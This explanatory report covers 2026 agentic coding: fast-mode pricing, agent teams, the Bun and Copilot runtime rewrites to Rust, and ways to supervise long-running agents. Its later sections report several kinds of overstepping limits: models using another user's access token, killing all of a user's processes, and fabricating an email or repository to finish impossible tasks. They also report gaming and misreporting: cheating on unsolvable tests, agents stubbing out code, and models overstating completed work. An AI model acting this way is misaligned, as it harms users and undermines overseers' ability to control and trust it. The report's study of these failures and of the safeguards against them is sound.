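Besides Claude Code, fast mode was available at launch in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Figma and Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Copilot at first offered it only to Enterprise customers (GitHub, *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview*). GitHub extended it to the Pro+, Max and Business plans with Opus 4.8 in June (GitHub, 2026).

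OpenAI sells a similar service. On 30 July 2026 it renamed its Priority processing "Fast mode" and raised the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol to as much as 2.5 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the price as twice the standard rate, or $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for shorter prompts. Anthropic charges the same for fast mode on Opus 5.5. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI counts fast and standard requests toward the same rate limit. If a large customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may serve some of its fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate for them.

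Other companies had sold faster responses before February 2026, but from different models. In August 2025, the chipmaker Cerebras offered an open-weight coding model from the Chinese Qwen family at a claimed 2,000 tokens per second, for $50 or $200 a month (Willison, 2025). Later that year, the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf released their own fast models on the same day.

OpenAI also took this approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras chips. It writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, about six times as fast as Opus 4.6 in fast mode. But Goedecke found that it got confused and made mistakes with tool calls that the full GPT-5.3-Codex would not make. Opus 4.6 in fast mode was slower than Spark and much more expensive than standard Opus 4.6, but it did not give users a weaker model.

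## How did long-running coding work change?

During 2026, developers who gave agents long jobs spent less time steering a single session and more time dividing the work, writing specifications and tests, and reviewing results. Agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode made parts of this easier. But two of the year's largest rewrites did not use agent teams, and users of rival tools made much the same changes.

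### From steering to managing

Addy Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes how long coding jobs used to go. A developer would ask Claude for something complex, such as changing how users log in across three services. Claude would get perhaps 60% of the way before it started mixing up details from different steps, and the developer would clear the conversation and start again.

With a team, the developer has to plan before any agent starts. Osmani compares this to managing engineers, and his advice on task size, file ownership and clear instructions matches Anthropic's. He thinks the main skill is breaking a problem into parts that agents can carry out, which means knowing what to build, what counts as correct and how to check it. He expects teams to save the most time on changes that affect several services, where agents could do days of sequential work in hours once they share a design,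 but he gives no timings to support this.

Osmani also warns that a busy team can produce a lot of code but little of value. He has seen developers spend more time arranging their agents than thinking about the product.

According to Own Your AI's *Claude Code Token Management* (2026), Reza Rezvani tested all the new features of Opus 4.6 and called agent teams the most significant, but also the one with the "most rough edges". He reported coordination failures and four times the token cost. The guide calls teams a "money pit (for now)" and blames the instructions and tool results that each agent sends repeatedly. That explains only part of the cost, since a single session also resends its history. The guide doesn't describe Rezvani's tasks, so it is hard to tell whether they suited a team.

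Some Anthropic staff have used agent teams for more than a single job. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who took over a team with a large backlog. One group of agents read every item, checked whether anyone was already working on it, and rated the difficulty of the rest. A second group took the easy and medium items and wrote the code. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made, but they later taught the agents to bring them only the difficult ones.

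Another team keeps a written roster of people and agents so everyone knows who is responsible for what. When releases became too much work, the team added an agent to manage them. Many of these teams also have one agent do a task and another check it. Some limit how much work the agents do in a day so people can keep up with the reviewing.

These agents work in shared Slack channels through Claude Tag, a product the article promotes. The people who work with them do the same kind of work Osmani describes, although the agents are not agent teams in the Claude Code sense.

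### What one job costs with all three features

Suppose a developer adding a payments page starts a team with a lead and three teammates, who build the server code, the page and the tests. The developer should choose the model, effort level and speed before starting the team, because teammates inherit the lead's effort level and keep the model and speed they start with. If the developer turns on fast mode later, only the lead gets faster. According to Anthropic, typing `/fast` while viewing a teammate only displays a notice.

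A saved role can have its own effort level, which Claude Code applies when a teammate with that role runs inside the lead's terminal. For example, a teammate that writes routine tests could work at low effort while the others stay at high.

The table shows the cost at Opus 4.6 launch prices. The token quantities are assumptions, and the figures exclude the charge for writing to the prompt cache. The fast mode price for cached input comes from *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, which lists $1 per million tokens for Opus 4.8 and describes that model's fast mode prices as a third of those for Opus 4.6.

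| Assumed tokens per agent | Standard price per million | Standard cost | Fast price per million | Fast cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 300,000 new input | $5.00 | $1.50 | $30 | $9 |
| 5 million cached input | $0.50 | $2.50 | $3 | $15 |
| 100,000 output | $25.00 | $2.50 | $150 | $15 |
| Total for one agent | | $6.50 | | $39 |
| Total for four agents | | $26.00 | | $156 |

Fast mode adds $130. At 60 tokens per second, each agent needs about 28 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, and fast mode cuts this to 11. The four agents work in parallel, so the developer gets the result at most 17 minutes sooner, at about $470 per hour saved. If one agent is delaying the other three, running only that agent in fast mode would save the same 17 minutes for an extra $32.50.

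Lower effort reduces both totals. If medium effort halved the output, the team would cost $5 less at standard speed and $30 less in fast mode. Claude would probably also make fewer tool calls, which would cut the cached input.

On Opus 5.5 at November prices, the same quantities of tokens would cost about $17 at standard speed and $34 in fast mode. A newer model would not use exactly as many tokens, but a fast team is clearly much less expensive than it was in February.

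Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its teammates run in plan mode, where they explore the code and propose an approach before editing anything. Anthropic doesn't give the team size, but since token use grows roughly in proportion to it, Anthropic must be assuming either about six teammates or heavy token use for planning. Without that extra planning, a lead with three teammates would use about four times as many tokens as one session. To save money, Anthropic recommends running teammates on the cheaper Sonnet model and shutting them down when they finish.

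For comparison, companies that use Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per working day, and 90% of users stay below $30. At standard speed, the example team would spend as much on one job as the average developer spends in two working days, rising to twelve days in fast mode.

Running several sessions also makes it easier to pay for fast mode by accident. Own Your AI mentions a developer who found that turning it off in one terminal left it on in another.

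### What people use Claude Code for

The largest public study of Claude Code is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used the transcripts to label each session with the one activity that best described it. Anthropic compared these labels with automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

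| Share of sessions | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software (deploying, configuring, monitoring) | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analyzing data | about 10% | about 20% |

Even with writing and data analysis sessions left out, the share spent on fixing code fell from about 37% to 24%. Growth in those sessions, which may have come from new users who aren't programmers, could therefore explain only part of the fall in debugging. Claude may have made fewer mistakes, or corrected more of them before the user had to ask. The value of the average session also rose by 27%, judging by what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace. Anthropic calls these price estimates coarse.

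People still made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four prompts, each leading to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The total of about forty actions is far less than a job that runs for days would involve. However, the study leaves out non-interactive use, such as jobs that a script starts overnight, and Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of the total.

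The study also gives some support to Osmani's view that instructions matter. When users seemed expert in the subject of their task, each prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Sessions by users of intermediate skill or better ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, so experts' choice of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap. But a model judged both skill and success from the same transcript, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

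In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues at Microsoft found a similar way of working among users of GitHub Copilot, a rival coding agent. They analyzed a June 2026 sample of 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens. Users wrote few prompts, and each one set off a long series of model and tool calls. Sessions averaged about 59 model calls and 7.3 million tokens.

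Long-running coding work had already raised GitHub's costs. In the spring, GitHub tightened usage limits and stopped accepting new customers for its individual plans. It explained that "long-running, parallelized sessions" regularly used far more resources than the plans allowed for (quoted in Willison, 2026).

None of these figures measure how many people adopted agent teams, changed the effort level or paid for fast mode. Anthropic put 5% of sessions in its category for testing code and orchestrating other agents, but it would probably count a session that used a team to build a new feature as building. The closest evidence on effort is Anthropic's remark in April that most Claude Code users had stayed on medium effort while it was the default.

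### How Bun moved to Rust in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code itself depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig, in which programmers have to release memory by hand. As a result, Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a rewrite would take three engineers who knew the code about a year. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he did it with Claude in eleven days in May 2026.

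Sumner used about 50 dynamic workflows rather than an agent team. Dynamic workflows are a Claude Code feature that divides a large task among many subagents and checks their output. Anthropic released the feature to the public on 28 May, two weeks after he finished. He also had an early version of Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Unlike teammates, who can choose their own tasks, the agents in Sumner's workflows followed a fixed sequence:

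1. One Claude translated a file or fixed an error.
2. Two others, which saw only the resulting change and none of the first one's reasoning, looked for ways in which it was wrong.
3. A fourth applied the corrections.

At peak, 16 of these groups ran at once, for a total of 64 agents. In one case, the new code passed a data structure to a library that would still need it later, then freed the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the library would have used freed memory. A reviewer caught the mistake before the code was merged.

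Before he let the agents write any code, Sumner spent about three hours talking with Claude about how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Another workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

Even so, the full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some of them ran git commands that set aside or discarded other agents' work. Sumner had Claude change the workflow to forbid those commands, then divided the agents among four copies, since a separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk.

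The next problem was about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner had asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, and some did this by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the workarounds stopped within a few hours. He handled most problems this way, by changing the instructions that produced the bad code instead of correcting the code himself.

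The agents used Bun's test suite to determine when they were finished. The suite makes about a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without changes. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

The job used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, which Sumner prices at about $165,000. His total matches rates of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, respectively. At those rates, rereading cached history cost about $72,000, more than twice as much as all the code, reviews and reasoning the agents wrote.

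The new version fixed 128 bugs but introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one check in Bun also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the check, but Rust's equivalent leaves it out of the version that users install. The file was therefore never added to the list in that version, and a feature that worked for the developers failed for some users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and Claude Code has used the Rust version since June.

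Willison (2026), in *8th July 2026*, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". It is also an unusually favorable case, because Sumner knew the code better than anyone, had a thorough test suite and could use an unreleased model. The claim that he saved a year is based on his own estimate.

### How GitHub moved Copilot's runtime to Rust

GitHub took a slower approach with the Copilot runtime, the harness that manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding agents. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the runtime's move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. He used Copilot, according to the title of his account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). Agent teams exist only in Claude Code, so this project did not use one either. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) summarizes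 the project but does not specify whether Toub ran subagents or separate sessions.

GitHub's AI-assisted rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Each pull request replaced one component in the main code, and old and new parts ran side by side, so GitHub was able to publish 135 releases during the move. Toub said the tokens cost about $120,000 and the work took three weeks of his own time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

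GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. He adds that no human read all the Rust code, which is easy to believe because the average pull request added more than 6,000 lines.

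Bun and the Copilot runtime each ended up at roughly 800,000 lines of Rust and cost similar amounts. The difference in time probably has more to do with how the engineers planned the work than with the agents. Sumner converted everything at once because he didn't want to write temporary code to connect two languages. GitHub accepted that extra work so it could keep releasing the product.

Both projects also had a working program to copy. Engineer's Codex argues that this makes rewrites especially suitable for agents because the old program serves as the specification, but that agents tend to miss behavior nobody wrote down. Sumner's 19 regressions are good examples of such misses. People still have to decide what a new product should do, and neither rewrite shows that agents have greatly sped up that decision.

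### Other ways to run agents in parallel

Developers were coordinating several coding agents before agent teams arrived in February. They used tools such as Conductor and Gas Town, and some found the unfinished team feature inside Claude Code and imitated it with subagents and scripts, as *Claude Code Swarms* recounts. An OpenAI engineer named Friel ran a similar project in December 2025. According to OpenAI, Codex rewrote Bazel Diff, a tool that decides which parts of a program need rebuilding, from Kotlin to Rust. Codex started subagents, kept a long-term plan, and created a "watchdog" agent to check that the work still met the requirements.

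Claude Code has since gained several alternatives to agent teams. Dynamic workflows, which arrived with Opus 4.8, can run hundreds of subagents on one task. Users can also let open sessions message each other without forming a team. This is useful when someone already has two sessions underway and wants to use information from one in the other.

When a message from another session reaches an idle one, Claude Code treats it as a new turn and sends the whole conversation to the model again, so even a short message can use many tokens. Users can tell a session to hold incoming messages instead. Anthropic now advises people to check whether subagents or messages between sessions would be enough before they set up a team.

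Competing products offer much of the same:

| Product | Parallel work |
| :- | :- |
| Codex | Subagents run as independent processes, each with its own security restrictions |
| Copilot in the VS Code editor | Subagents have separate context windows but share one editor session |
| Copilot's software kit for developers | A program can start a "fleet" of subagents with one command |
| Copilot's desktop app | Models from several companies can criticize the same piece of code |

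*Project Polaris Lands in August* (Vaughan, 2026) compares the subagents in Codex and Copilot. The fleet command appears in *github-copilot-sdk 0.1.0* (docs.rs). In June, GitHub (2026) announced the reviews by several models. These reviews may catch mistakes that teammates running on the same model all miss.

### How much can be traced to the three features

Agent teams, adaptive thinking and fast mode were only some of the changes between January and September 2026 that could help a coding agent finish a long job it had previously failed. In those months Anthropic released five stronger models, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. It also made the million-token context window available at the standard price and added automatic summaries of long conversations to the API. It changed Claude Code almost daily, and once made it noticeably worse.

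Better models probably account for much of the improvement. The C compiler project got further with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, although Carlini's methods may have improved too. In a later experiment with OpenAI's models, subagents helped less as the models got better. GitHub also compared its own harness with those of the companies that make the models. The same model solved about as many tasks in GitHub's harness as in its maker's, and the differences were within normal variation between runs. But benchmark tasks are usually small enough for one agent, so this comparison is weak evidence about a harness that has to coordinate 64 agents.

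The harness can matter a great deal for that kind of job. Sumner says that without dynamic workflows, he would have had to write his own harness to keep so many agents running. He could presumably have written one, as Carlini did for his sixteen agents, but most developers don't have the time or experience.

The shift toward planning and review also happened where none of the three features were available. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built with Codex from an empty repository. After five months, the repository had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. The agents even wrote the first version of their own instructions for working in it.

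Anthropic's features made some of the changes possible. With agent teams, Claude Code users could run agents that coordinated with one another without having to write scripts for it. Adaptive thinking meant users could stop guessing at thinking budgets, and fast mode let them pay for a shorter wait without switching to a weaker model.

Anthropic's study can't show whether the three features caused the fall in debugging. Four of its seven months came before the features' February release, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 during the study period. To connect the fall to a feature, Anthropic would have to compare similar users on the same model with and without that feature.

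Neither rewrite used an agent team, so they are not evidence for that feature. Adaptive thinking probably played a part in the Bun rewrite, because Fable 5 always has thinking turned on. That also means Sumner could not have run the job without it to see how much it helped.

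## How can people supervise agents that work for hours without them?

People who leave agents to work alone have to do most of their supervising before the agents start and after they finish. They can restrict what the agents may do, require tests to pass before a task closes, and review the result before anyone uses it. Supervising agents while they work is harder because few people read every permission request carefully, and newer Claude models hide their reasoning by default.

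### Permissions in a team

Claude Code's permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without asking. According to Anthropic, a teammate starts in the lead's mode unless that mode is `dontAsk`, which allows only tools the user has approved in advance. If the user started the lead with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, every teammate skips the permission checks too. The user can change a single teammate's mode only after that teammate has started.

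When a teammate needs permission, its request appears in the lead's session, where the user has to answer it. Several teammates can produce a lot of requests, so Anthropic suggests approving common operations before the team starts.

An agent can't give consent on the user's behalf. If the user refuses to let a teammate delete an old database table, that teammate may not ask another one to delete it, and a teammate's message that "the user has agreed" doesn't count as approval. Claude Code tells the recipient that such messages come from another Claude session. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) replaces most permission prompts and also reviews each message before delivery.

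If the lead is in plan mode, a new teammate can only read files until it has written a plan and sent the lead an approval request. Claude Code approves this request as soon as it arrives, so nobody checks whether the plan is good. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission checks.

This removes a check that people seem to take seriously. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but 3% of its requests to take individual actions. A user who wants to review a teammate's plan could make planning a separate task and ask for the code after reading the plan.

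### From manual approval to auto mode

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. If auto mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

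Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose database was at risk. But real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

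Auto mode mainly guards against dangerous actions, not bad code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because users can review them through version control. This means an agent can introduce a bug or loosen a test without triggering the classifier. The classifier also sometimes identifies a dangerous action but wrongly treats it as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

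### Hooks that reject unfinished work

A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a particular point in a session. The `TaskCompleted` hook runs when an agent marks a task complete, or when a teammate ends its turn with a task still in progress. If the script exits with code 2, the task stays open and Claude receives the script's error message. This is a shortened version of an example from Anthropic:

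```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! npm test; then
  echo "Fix the failing tests first." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

A `TeammateIdle` hook can keep a teammate working in the same way, for example if the program it was supposed to build doesn't exist yet. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can block it, so it suits rules such as "no database writes".

The test hook above runs for every task, and teammates normally work in the same folder, so one teammate's half-finished edit can make the tests fail and stop another from closing a finished task. The script receives the task's title and usually the teammate's name, so it could run only the relevant tests and leave the full suite for a final task that depends on all the others.

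### What Opus 4.6 did without asking

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 says the model was at times too eager in coding and computer-use tasks and took risky actions without asking for permission. Several examples come from Anthropic's own staff, who used early versions of the model:

- Claude needed to open a pull request but wasn't logged in to GitHub. It found an access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used that.
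- It set an environment variable whose name included `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`.
- It thought one process it had started was broken, and shut down all of the user's processes on that system.

An automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code during this period. It found occasional incidents of the same kind, but nothing more worrying.

Anthropic also gave the models coding problems with no solution, to see whether they would admit this or cheat. Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases, compared with 55% for Opus 4.5. When the prompt told the models not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks, the rates fell to 23% for Opus 4.6 and 35% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic then tested both models on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, with Opus 4.5 as the grader. Opus 4.6 was better at checking files before acting and avoiding destructive commands.

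The computer-use tests, in which the model operates programs through their windows and buttons, gave worse results. Anthropic altered the environment so that the model couldn't complete the task as intended. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes made up the email and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and an issue to tag. It used such workarounds more often than earlier models and, unlike them, kept using them even when the system prompt discouraged this. But in coding, better instructions reduced the problem, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly.

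At launch, Anthropic reported a "low rate of misaligned behaviors" for the model and said it was as well aligned as Opus 4.5. That summary describes an automated audit of behavior such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. The evidence of overreach comes mostly from other tests and from staff reports, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the summary, but the announcement didn't mention it.

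A low rate of harmful actions is also less reassuring when an agent works for hours. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful. A session of 40 actions would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one, while a team that takes 5,000 actions overnight would have a 39% chance.

Later models seem to overreach less. According to a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that more capable model had a 0.8% rate of destructive actions on production systems, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6.

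### When no agent checks the whole

A team can also fail because every agent stays within its own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on five Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In the programming tasks, each team had a project manager that divided the work but could not edit files, and eight coders that could not message one another.

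In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them without treating anyone else would cost $1,445 per patient, while a program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people. The agents were given both goals and had to choose a compromise.

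Across about 30 runs of each setup, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases on average than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in the teams noticed the harm in only about 27% of runs, and some of those agents ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should fix it.

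The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows the part of that gain that the differences in testing, noticing and fixing could explain.

| Change | Gain, all five models | Gain, Opus 4.6 | Share accounted for |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 34.8 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | −2.8 points | 74% |
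| Named safety lead | 26.4 points | 37.6 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 7.3 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 36.1 points | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with every coder. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but the researchers think it made them more cautious in their own parts.

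Group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but not with Opus 4.6. Code review didn't reliably close the gap, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager, even when the reviewer's instructions focused on safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably work either. Giving that responsibility to one coder worked much better.

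It is more certain that the team setup improved the results than why it did. The researchers assigned the setups at random, but they only observed whether agents tested and fixed the program, so those behaviors may not have caused the improvement.

The second programming task also gives the explanation less support. Agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles. Teams were again less safe than single agents, by about 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. But testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the average gap, and that share was not statistically significant. The safety lead alone raised the average score by 1.5 points, while the lead and document together recovered 8.5 points of the 12.4-point gap between teams and single agents.

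The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly worse on ethics than single agents, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above those of single agents. The gaps were smaller with the other models.

### Would a Claude Code team behave the same way?

As in Claude Code, one agent in the programming teams divides the job, the others have separate context windows, and all of them work on shared files. But these teams had eight coders instead of the three to five teammates Anthropic recommends, and the coders in the basic version could neither message each other nor choose their own tasks. The teams also ran in the researchers' own harness. A Claude Code lead can edit files and normally combines the results, so at least one agent has a reason to look at the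 whole. The gaps may therefore differ in size in Claude Code.

Claude Code users can easily try these remedies by putting the safety requirements in CLAUDE.md, which every teammate reads, and asking for a teammate responsible for testing the complete program. That teammate needs permission to change any file, which conflicts with Anthropic's advice to give each teammate its own files. Making the safety check depend on all the other tasks would avoid most of the conflict, because the other teammates would have finished editing by then.

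### What a supervisor can read

Reading Claude's reasoning might help a supervisor catch mistakes earlier, but Anthropic provides at most a summary, and newer models omit it unless the developer asks for it. If Claude skips thinking on a simple request, there is nothing to summarize. A program can tell hidden reasoning from skipped reasoning because hidden reasoning leaves an empty thinking block and skipped reasoning leaves no block at all.

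Asking Claude to explain its reasoning in the answer doesn't reliably get around this, since some models may refuse. Some newer models write short progress updates between tool calls, which developers can display through a beta setting. A supervisor who reads an update such as "the retry code never renews the token, so I'm adding that" learns what Claude is about to change, but not which other explanations it considered.

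Anthropic leaves out the summary for speed. It says that showing a summary instead of the full reasoning prevents misuse. It doesn't say there what misuse it means, but several Hacker News users suspected that Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from training models on Claude's reasoning. When Claude Code began hiding the text, Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, said most people didn't look at it.

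Some users replied that they did use Claude's reasoning. One stopped Claude when its reasoning went off track, though he more often read it afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Another noticed from the reasoning that his own prompt had left something out. A third used scripts that monitored his unsupervised agents and interrupted them when words such as "pragmatic" appeared, because in his experience they meant Claude was about to take a shortcut.

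Others in the discussion doubted that the reasoning text was a good guide. One had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing. Another quoted Anthropic research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints to reach its answers but mentioned them only 25% of the time. The reasoning therefore can't be relied on as a full account of why Claude did something, but it can still help users catch mistakes, as some had. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found no reasoning that seriously misrepresented what the model did, but it said its tools for studying this were limited.

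### Passing tests and finished work

Carlini, who ran the compiler project, worries that people will see an autonomous agent's tests pass and assume the job is done, which he says is rarely true. His own compiler passed nearly all its tests but still had serious gaps. He used to look for security holes in large companies' products, and he is concerned about programmers deploying software they have never checked themselves.

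An agent's own report isn't enough to show that its work is finished. In a sample of conversations that users had rated or safety filters had flagged, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misstated how much it had completed more often than Opus 4.5. In a second test, which replayed problem conversations from older models, Opus 4.6 did so less often than Opus 4.5. Neither result justifies accepting a report of completion without checking the work.

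Tests are better evidence if the agents can't weaken them. Anthropic's guide to hooks shows how to block edits to protected files, which could include the test folder. A hook that applies only to Claude's editing tools would miss a shell command that changes the same file, so it is safer to run the final tests from a copy the agents can't reach. It also helps to keep some tests hidden, as Anthropic does in its own evaluations to catch code that works only for the cases the model has seen.

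The small, self-contained tasks that Anthropic recommends for teams also make human review practical. A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 200 hours to read Carlini's 100,000-line compiler, but less than an hour to read a 400-line change.

Review matters most just before deployment. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents work overnight in auto mode and return pull requests for people to review in the morning. If reviewers can't read everything, they should at least read the code that handles logins, payments and data deletion, and run the program themselves before releasing it to customers.
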